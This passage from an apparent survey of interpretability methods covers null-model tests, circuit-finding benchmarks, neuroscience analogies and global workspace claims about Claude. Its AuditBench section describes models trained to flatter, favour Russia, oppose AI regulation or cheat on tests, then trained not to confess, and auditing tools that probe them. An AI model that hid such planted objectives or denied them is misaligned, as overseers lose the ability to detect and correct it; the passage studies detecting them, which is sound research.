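
- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without a correction.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a single direction and the model uses a circle.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
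- **Mismatch:** the researcher measures one thing, such as whether a probe can read sentiment, and makes a claim about another, such as whether the network computes it.

### A test against random networks

To test a finding, the researcher applies the same method to B null networks, which lack the claimed mechanism, and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of nulls that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

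If 20 random networks all score lower than the trained one, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them matches it, p = 2/21, or about 0.095. Adding 1 to both the number of random networks that match or beat the trained one and the total number of random networks keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few random networks there are.

The size of the difference matters too. Suppose a probe has an accuracy of 0.85 on the trained network and averages 0.70 on the random ones, while guessing gives 0.50. The relevant effect is 0.15 rather than 0.35, because the probe gains the other 0.20 even when the network is untrained.

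*Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 nulls each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on randomly initialised BERTs. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat the nulls.

In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia 160M. The null networks kept the trained embeddings but had random layers. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 times the typical variation among nulls. Pythia therefore seems to learn something about location in its layers, though much less than a comparison with guessing would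 suggest.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The probes had only 1,000 sentences and 768 inputs, and averaging over all the tokens may have hidden a difference. Researchers who test many layers also need more nulls. The simplest correction for 12 layers divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, which gives about 0.0042. With 100 nulls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, so no layer could pass. The test needs at least 239 nulls. That is feasible for a probe, but a sparse autoencoder would have to be retrained on every null network.

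### What each null rules out

The paper lists several kinds of null model, which preserve different amounts of the original network and therefore test different alternative explanations.

| Null | What it preserves | What a higher score on the real network rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | The probe can fit any labels equally well |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the text | Random layers pass on enough information about the words |
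| Random layers, trained embeddings | The above, and what training stored about each token | The embeddings already contained the answer |
| One random layer | The rest of the trained network | That layer's training made no difference |
| Partly trained network | The architecture and early training | The result was already there at that stage |
| Randomly rotated stream | All distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would do equally well |

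Shuffled labels are the weakest of these nulls for a claim about training, because even a BERT with random weights would pass if its activations preserved the words. A rotated stream is useful for testing claims about single coordinates, as de Varda and colleagues did, but not for testing an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the rotated direction.

A network that beats all these nulls may still lack the claimed mechanism. The comparison with random weights shows that training made a difference, but training changes many things at once. A deception probe could perform better on the trained network than on every random one and still be detecting role-playing rather than deception. To rule that out, a researcher needs a control with role-playing but no deception.

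Enkhbayar's knockoffs provide a null model for individual latents. Even under ideal conditions, they limit only the average proportion of false discoveries over many repetitions, so any one list of selected latents may exceed that limit.

### When several explanations fit

Null tests can't choose between explanations that fit the network equally well. To define this problem, *Dead Salmons* describes an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about the network. The researcher must state which questions, or queries, it should answer and how much each one counts. They must also state which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

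L(e) = average over queries q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. The problem is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has decided to ignore.

Familiar scores fit this definition. For a probe, each query is a request for an activation's label, and the permitted explanations are linear classifiers. For causal abstraction, the queries are interchange interventions, and D is 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they don't, so interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e).

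The paper distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. An explanation is underspecified if the data leave too many candidates, as when different probes fit the same labels but disagree on new text. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example only simple probes. Behaviour is overdetermined if the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce it. The remedy then is to make more queries, usually through more targeted interventions.

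The paper's smallest example is overdetermined. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X. A circuit consists of the neurons that the researcher keeps, with the others set to 0. If X is 1 half the time, the circuits make these errors:

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
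|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without interventions, three circuits match the network's output on every input: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A alone and B alone tied, and no general rule can break the tie because exchanging the two neurons leaves the network unchanged. Setting neurons to 1 separates the circuits, because only the circuit with both neurons still matches the network in every case. For example, if X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0.

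The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a language model nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the candidate explanations, especially if a backup becomes active only in some contexts. Until someone finds those interventions, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, which in this example means reporting that either neuron is sufficient.

### Realism and simplicity

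A realist about mechanisms would object that a network runs a particular algorithm, whether or not the evidence identifies it. According to the paper, this may be true, but a realist who claims to have found the algorithm still needs evidence against the alternatives. The example fits realism quite well, because the network has two neurons that copy the input and the full set of interventions reveals both. Realism is harder to defend when the disagreement is about what a neuron represents, as with the XOR network in the previous section, where both interpretations describe the same neurons with the same values.

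Scientists in other fields often choose the simplest explanation that fits. The paper would allow this as a stated assumption, but the simplest explanation is not always unique. Many incompatible circuits in Méloux's small networks were both perfectly faithful and as small as possible. The simplest explanation can also be incomplete. In the two-neuron network, it leaves out a neuron that affects the output, and in GPT-2 Small, the smaller circuit for the task with Mary and John was more faithful but less complete.

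### Networks that contain a known algorithm

Another way to test a method is to build a network around a known algorithm and see whether the method finds it. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. But compiled networks are unlike trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*.

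Gupta and colleagues therefore train networks to contain a chosen circuit. They assign each step of the algorithm to a component, such as an attention head. During training, they apply the same interchange intervention to the step and to its component, and penalise the network if its output differs from the algorithm's.

This doesn't stop other components from contributing to the output. Suppose the algorithm multiplies x by 3 and then adds 2. A network might have one component that computes 3x, as intended, and two spare ones that add x and −x to the output. Every answer would be correct, and swapping the intended component's value between runs would have the right effect. But copying the first spare component's value from a run with x = 4 into a run with x = 1 would change the output from 5 to 8. Gupta and colleagues' stricter training also swaps the spare components' values and penalises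 any change in the output.

Of the 86 small transformers in the collection, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified circuit for the task with Mary and John. Their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than the weights Tracr produces are. They also respond more like ordinary networks when researchers remove components that a circuit-finding method has rejected.

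Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits on an initial set of these models. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and drops those with little effect, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, did poorly. A variant called EAP with integrated gradients, which combines gradients from several points between two inputs, was a strong competitor to ACDC.

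These networks are probably too easy in some respects. The strict training removes the kind of backup that made ablations misleading in Chinchilla, so each network has one circuit by design. Each network also performs only one task and, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, has too few features to show superposition. A method that fails on such a network has a serious problem, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a language model.

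### Faithful circuits and correct circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested circuit-finding methods on one network with a known circuit and on four ordinary language models. For the known circuit, they used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked true connections above false ones. For the ordinary models, they could measure only faithfulness:

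f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(model) − m(empty circuit))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a second prompt. They calculated f for circuits of many sizes and averaged its distance from 1. A distance of 0 means that the circuit matches the model at every size. The table gives results for the task with Mary and John.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 Small, distance | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, distance |
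|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the tasks and models. All the EAP versions in the table beat random circuits by a wide margin, so these methods find connections that matter. But faithfulness poorly predicts which method finds the right circuit. Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small, yet did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which compare vectors without any intervention, gave much less faithful circuits but matched integrated gradients over inputs on the known one. Mueller and colleagues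 suggest that exact patching did poorly because it used fewer examples and tested connections one at a time.

The known-circuit column comes from one small network, and random scores differed from the expected 0.5 by 0.06. Differences of a few hundredths in that column therefore mean little, but the failure of exact patching is too large to dismiss.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four circuit-finding methods. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Both approaches matched or slightly improved on the best earlier distances in several cases, but a distance of 0.03 left little room for improvement. The second team's method did much worse than the earlier ones on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, with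 a distance of 0.45 against 0.13 for one version of integrated gradients. Only three teams entered this part. The published results have no scores for their methods on the known circuit, so the competition measured progress in faithfulness but not in finding the correct circuit.

MIB's other part tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the continent of a city, and change it by an interchange intervention. In Gemma 2 2B, distributed alignment search changed the continent correctly in 75% of tests on average across layers. Selected coordinates of the stream reached 66%, selected sparse autoencoder latents 64%, and the whole vector 48%. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it trains its directions on the same measure that the test uses. Coordinates and latents can be compared more fairly because Mueller and colleagues selected both with the same procedure.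 The latents were generally no better than the coordinates.

This part of the benchmark has proposed algorithms but no known answers. All the methods did poorly at finding a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. They may have missed it, or the models may add in some other way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. In the later competition, non-linear methods improved results on this part substantially. Sutter's result makes such gains hard to interpret, because a flexible enough alignment can do the computation itself.

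### Audits of planted behaviours

In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier audit in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. People can't repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor.

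Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from documents that described the behaviour. A second round of training, in one of two forms, taught the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in total. An agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the behaviour was right.

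With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It removed the chat format and had the model continue raw text from many varied openings written by a second language model. When the agent wrote the openings itself, the tool gave no improvement. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also used only the model's outputs and had a second model write prompts.

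Tools that read or changed activations did worse than these three. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, they raised success from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group, and steering towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because steered models reported faults they didn't have.

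A sparse autoencoder did help in one case. The agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose latents pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But the agent found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that used only outputs.

These scores measure the agent as well as the tool. In a model that cheated on programming tests, latents for the format of programming problems were active, but the agent didn't ask the right follow-up questions, though a more capable agent might have. Three of the activation-based tools also used the same 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered behaviours that depend on a particular context.

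How researchers plant a behaviour matters even more. Continuing raw text worked best on models trained on documents, where it succeeded in over 80% of runs, probably because it resembles how those models learned the behaviour. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations. A behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse, so reading activations could help even less there than these modest gains suggest.

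### Judging methods by their usefulness

Audits are well suited to a pragmatic standard, which judges a method by whether it helps with a practical task. An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour has succeeded even if the tool's explanation of the model was incomplete or was one of several that fit. By this standard, the AuditBench results do not yet justify the extra access that activation-based tools need, although these tools may do better on other tasks.

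*Dead Salmons* shares the pragmatic view of explanations, and its framework exempts exploratory work, which only aims to suggest hypotheses. But the paper argues that tests of usefulness need null models too. For example, an agent with ten guesses could name flattery for almost any chat model. Running the same audit on the original Llama would show how often the agent "finds" a behaviour that nobody planted.

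## Can neural networks be studied with the methods of neuroscience?

Probes, ablation and steering all have older counterparts in neuroscience. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), both fields try to explain how large numbers of connected units transform representations over several stages. The methods are easy to transfer, but how much they explain is less clear. When two researchers applied them to a computer chip whose workings they already knew, the results resembled findings about real brains but didn't explain how the chip worked.

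### The methods side by side

Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate changes with a property of the stimulus, such as brightness. The closest counterpart in interpretability is the set of passages that activate a sparse autoencoder latent. Interpretability researchers have far more data than neuroscientists, because they can record every unit on millions of inputs. But they often label a latent using only the passages that activate it most, whereas a tuning curve covers the whole range of responses.

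Decoding predicts what an animal saw or did from its recorded neural activity. A linear decoder is mathematically the same as a linear probe, but a probe's success is less surprising because it receives the entire residual stream vector. Neural recordings usually cover only a small sample of an animal's neurons, so it is informative when even that sample is enough to make the prediction.

Brain lesions destroy tissue, often many cells at once, and the brain may reorganise afterwards. Ablation removes one chosen component of a network for a single run. The weights don't change, so the model can't relearn, but later layers can compensate within that run, as they did in the language model Chinchilla.

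Neuroscientists can also stimulate neurons, for example with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen cells on or off. Steering gives finer control because it can shift thousands of coordinates of the residual stream at once, each by an exact amount. Either method can put the system in a state it would never reach on its own.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems whose units don't correspond, such as a brain and a language model. The researcher gives both systems the same stimuli and calculates how differently each system responds to every pair. If aᵢ is the list of system A's responses to stimulus i,

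D_A(i, j) = 1 − r(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where r is the correlation across units. The same calculation for system B gives D_B. The RSA score is the rank correlation between the two sets of dissimilarities:

RSA = Spearman correlation of D_A(i, j) and D_B(i, j) over all pairs i < j

Suppose the stimuli are photographs of a cat, a dog and a car.

| Pair | Brain | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
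| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Network 1 puts the pairs in the same order as the brain, so its score is 1. Network 2 reverses the last two, so its score is 0.5.

A high score in representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't show that two systems compute in the same way. If the images show two animals on grass and a car on a road, a network that registers only the background colour could score well. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) raises a similar question about whether a good match between a network and brain recordings favours one architecture over another. In the residual stream, massive activations can also hide most of the differences between two tokens from RSA.

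### A microprocessor studied like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested standard neuroscience analyses on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, nearly unchanged, in an early Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treating the games as three behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the data cover only their startup.

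Engineers have a complete explanation of this chip. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes the contents of its registers (small internal stores) or communicates with the outside world. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would lead towards this description.

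For the lesion study, they forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. The lesion had no effect for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 lesions stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The transistors implement simple general functions, such as addition, so it would be naive to call any of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". If *Donkey Kong* is the only game that needs a particular operation before its first frame, damaging that operation will stop only *Donkey Kong*. Correcting for the number of tests, which removed the false result in the dead salmon, wouldn't help here because the effects are real and the mistake is in the researcher's interpretation.

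The other analyses also found real structure:

| Analysis | Finding | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel | None of the five examples shown is directly related to that pixel's brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs, but strong across the group | Very simple interactions produced the same pattern as in brains |
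| Average activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were side effects of the computation |
| Granger causality | Some true influences between parts of the chip | It missed one obvious influence in *Pitfall* and suggested a false one in *Donkey Kong* |
| Reduction to six components | Some components followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | This gave little insight into how the chip processes information |

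X Granger-causes Y if X's past improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. X can improve this prediction without having a causal effect on Y.

Like a sparse autoencoder, non-negative matrix factorisation, the last method in the table, rewrites activity as a sum of learned patterns with non-negative weights. Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared each component with 25 known signals. The matches they show are real, but a researcher unfamiliar with the chip could easily conclude that these signals were central to how it works.

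Missing data can't explain these failures. The simulation had no noise and generated about 1.5 gigabytes per second, and Jonas and Kording had the full wiring diagram and could change any transistor. Language model researchers often cite the same advantages over neuroscientists, so the study gives reason to doubt that complete access is enough to understand a system.

The chip read each game's program from separate memory, so its wiring could not have shown what distinguished *Donkey Kong* from *Pitfall*. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, which researchers can inspect, and this difference weakens the comparison. But a prompt also works partly like a program, and the same attention head may serve many tasks, as the chip's adders do. Finding that a head matters for one task therefore doesn't show that it is specialised for that task.

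Jonas and Kording describe their experiment as a test of the "naïve use" of these methods and warn against generalising too easily from a chip to a brain. They also suggest improvements, including experiments that isolate one computation, theories that predict parts such as adders, and methods that look for hierarchical structure. Some circuit research already follows the first two suggestions. Wang and colleagues compared prompts that differed only in their names, and causal abstraction starts from a proposed algorithm. The criticism applies more strongly to studies that collect a list of latents or important heads and then look for an explanation that fits.

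### Levels of analysis and reverse inference

David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed understanding a system at three levels: the problem it solves (computational), the representations and steps it uses (algorithmic), and the physical parts that carry out those steps (implementation). In GPT-2 Small's task with Mary and John, the problem is to choose the name that appears only once. The algorithm detects the repeated name and copies the other, and 26 attention heads implement most of it.

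Evidence at one level may be of little use for understanding another. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for addition showed two separate paths rather than the school method of carrying the one, which its correct sums might suggest. Conversely, a successful ablation shows that a part matters but not what step it performs. The small XOR network had two interpretations even though every neuron's value was known.

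*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* generalises this into an objection to starting from the parts. It calls the microprocessor result "sobering" and asks whether examining the processor is the best way to infer the processes that govern behaviour. Van Bree (2023) also uses Marr's levels to organise research on neural mechanisms, and uses two well-explained systems from outside neuroscience to show what an explanation should contain.

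Language model researchers have an advantage at the computational level, because they know exactly what training rewarded. But "predict the next token" is too general to explain what a model does when it adds two numbers or plans a rhyme, so researchers still have to work out which smaller problem the model is solving.

Reverse inference is a separate mistake. A researcher observes activity that usually accompanies some mental process and concludes that the process is taking place. For example, a brain region may be active when people are afraid, but if it is also active when they are surprised, its activity doesn't show fear. By Bayes' rule,

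P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) · P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose a model deceives someone in 1% of texts, and a latent is active in 90% of those texts and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 texts, the latent will be active in 90 deceptive ones and 495 others, so the probability of deception when it is active is only about 15%.

The same problem affects readings from the J-lens. The word "fake" may appear when a model processes its situation as a possible test, but also when the text is about forged paintings. This is easier to deal with in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can run the model on millions of ordinary texts and measure how often the word appears without the suspected process. They still need an independent way to tell which texts involve that process.

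### What complete access makes possible

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, gives the best-known argument that artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron on any number of inputs without noise or fatigue, inspect every weight, and change individual neurons or connections. They can also share a network, so different laboratories can study the same neuron for years, which neuroscientists can't do with a biological neuron.

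Two of Olah's other advantages apply mainly to image models. The first is weight-tying, which makes many neurons copies of one another. By his estimate, early vision in the image network InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct neurons, while the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million. Transformers also reuse their weights at every token position, but a large one still has far too many neurons to study one by one. The second advantage is feature visualisation, which adjusts an image, starting from random noise, until it strongly activates a neuron. Whatever appears in the image is there because it increased the neuron's activity. Text is harder to optimise this way because tokens can't change gradually.

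Olah made a similar case at Cosyne, a neuroscience conference, in 2026. ccli (2026), a neuroscientist working from notes on the talk, reports in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* that Olah argued that if researchers can't understand language models, they probably can't understand the brain either. ccli accepts this but thinks it missed the audience's interests, since many neuroscientists want to understand animals rather than intelligent systems in general.

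The microprocessor study shows that access to a system isn't enough to explain it, so Olah's argument depends on how researchers use that access. Path patching, for example, requires repeating exactly the same run with one change. Jonas and Kording could have done something similar on the chip, but they recorded only whether each game started after a lesion.

Another reply is that trained networks resemble brains more than they resemble chips. People designed the 6502 chip, with separate modules and one type of transistor, whereas learning shapes both brains and neural networks. ccli describes earlier work in which the first layers of image networks and early sensory areas responded to similar things, while later layers resembled more abstract brain regions. *Towards a Unified Interpretability* points out that neuroscience and interpretability both began by studying single neurons and later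 moved to patterns across many neurons.

Others deny that neural networks resemble brains. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Even if Cobb is right, borrowed methods such as ablation can still work on transformers, as long as researchers have tested them on transformers.

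*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) reverses the usual argument by proposing that neuroscientists test their tools on artificial networks. Neuroscientists have little evidence that their common tools find what they are looking for, and artificial networks suit such tests because researchers can observe and manipulate them perfectly. *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (Lindsay and Bau, 2023) repeats the proposal and argues that researchers who apply neuroscience methods to artificial networks would learn most about the methods themselves. The Transmitter reports that Lindsay has since proposed merging the relevant fields into one, called "neural systems understanding", and thinks neuroscience would benefit most.

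Observing a network perfectly doesn't reveal which algorithm it uses. If nobody knows how a language model adds, researchers can't use its addition to check whether a method finds the right algorithm. They need to calibrate methods on networks with known circuits, like those in *InterpBench*, and it remains uncertain how well the results apply to large models.

### The global workspace as a test case

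Anthropic's J-space study draws on a theory from neuroscience as well as its methods. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them, including those that produce speech.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has five functional properties of a workspace. The model can report the J-space's contents, bring them up when instructed to, use them to reason in steps, and apply the same content to different tasks, while most other processing happens outside it. They also claim that the J-space operates only in certain layers, has limited capacity and connects unusually broadly to the model's weights. They don't claim that the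 model reproduces the brain's full architecture and take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment. The cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark. They helped to develop the neuronal version of the theory, so they have an interest in its success, but they also identify several differences:

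| Feature | In the brain, according to the theory | In Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | One representation at a time; human working memory holds about 3 or 4 items | About 25 tokens, perhaps forming around six coherent ideas |
| Entry | "Ignition", a sudden jump to widespread activity about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus | Ambiguous input settles on one interpretation in later layers |
| Sharing | Loops between brain regions sustain and spread the activity | Information passes forward through the layers |
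| Physical basis | Neurons with long-distance connections, concentrated in certain regions | The same units also carry content outside the workspace |

The lack of recurrent loops in transformers may matter less than it seems. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers could act as successive moments in time, and that each generated token feeds back into later computation.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing the theory's prediction of ignition by presenting an image at gradually increasing contrast. If the J-space works like the brain's workspace, its contents should switch on suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises smoothly. Anthropic later found an abrupt choice between two interpretations of ambiguous input, which is consistent with this prediction but isn't enough to show that contents compete for limited space, as the theory also requires. In another later test,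 holding a concept in mind made arithmetic only moderately worse.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes another proposal, which adapts a test called trace conditioning. Animals can learn that one event predicts another without conscious access if the two events overlap, but according to the theory they need conscious access if there is a gap of a second or two. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space content impaired prediction of the last word at longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. Longer gaps may make the task easier for any deletion to disrupt, so this result needs a comparison with other deletions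 of the same size.

The objection about reverse inference applies to some of the evidence for self-monitoring. The word "damn" appeared in the J-space when Claude failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, which Dehaene and Naccache relate to error monitoring in humans. To support that interpretation, researchers would need to know how often "damn" appears when the model has made no mistake, and whether removing it affects how the model responds to its errors.

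### A set, a stream or a workspace

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, divide the workspace claim into three:

- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **Privileged stream:** these representations also form a unified whole, for example because they share mechanisms that control what enters and where it goes.
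- **Global workspace:** the stream also connects specialised modules in the way the theory describes.

They find strong evidence for the first claim but aren't fully convinced of the second. Representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing could be available through separate mechanisms, and the J-lens would find both because both affect future words. Their broad influence isn't strong evidence of a common mechanism either, because the lens selects directions with large effects.

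Three results point towards a stream. Only a limited number of J-lens vectors are active at once, earlier contents affect later ones during reasoning, and some attention heads carry J-space content especially well. But the lens can miss concepts that have no single-token name, so it may underestimate capacity. The attention heads' scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space. Butlin and colleagues would be more convinced if individual heads carried most of it accurately.

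The third claim has the least support. Gurnee and colleagues report no evidence of clearly separated modules, and without modules it is unclear what broadcasting to all of them would mean. Butlin and colleagues still accept "global workspace" as a description and note that the traditional account may be idealised even for humans.

The commentaries differ more on consciousness. Butlin and colleagues distinguish access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and action, from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. They think the results should modestly raise the probability that language models have subjective experience, but they remain highly uncertain. Dehaene and Naccache expect the supposed gap between the two kinds of consciousness to disappear once science explains access in enough detail. They also stress what Claude lacks, including a body and lasting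 memories of its conversations.

### Borrowing a method and borrowing a theory

A method borrowed from neuroscience needs to work on neural networks, which researchers can test with controls and cases where the answer is known. Replacing "spider" with "ant" would still change Claude's answer from 8 to 6 even if global workspace theory turned out to be wrong about the brain, because the experiment depends only on the model's behaviour.

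A theory's origin can limit where it applies. Butlin and colleagues point out that scientists developed global workspace theory mainly to distinguish conscious from unconscious states in humans. The theory could therefore leave out conditions that all humans meet, such as having a living body, even if those conditions are necessary for consciousness. A language model might then satisfy the theory without being conscious.

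The theory can still be useful even if the analogy is incomplete. It led Gurnee's group to test several properties together, and Dehaene and Naccache used it to propose specific predictions. But a name such as "workspace" suggests properties that nobody has tested, so each property needs its own evidence.

### What divides the two sides

Sceptics and supporters disagree about whether the microprocessor failure was due to the methods or to how Jonas and Kording used them. The benchmark results give some support to both sides. On *MIB*'s known circuit, exact patching failed despite complete access to the network, while a gradient-based method did well. Some methods can therefore recover a known mechanism, but we can't tell which ones will from how precise they appear.

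They also disagree about what counts as understanding. Jonas and Kording wanted a description that connects every level, from transistors to instructions. No one has explained a language model this way. An easier standard, which they trace to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, is that someone understands a system if they can fix it when it breaks. Anthropic's researchers came closer to this standard when they traced Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data, but the results of *AuditBench* were less encouraging.

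A network's resemblance to the brain matters most to people who want to apply a theory from neuroscience to the network or use the network to draw conclusions about the brain. Image networks and sensory areas of the brain respond in similar ways, which supports some transfer between the two but doesn't show that language models have a workspace. The most useful evidence for a workspace would show that concepts compete to enter the J-space and that the same mechanisms carry most of its contents.
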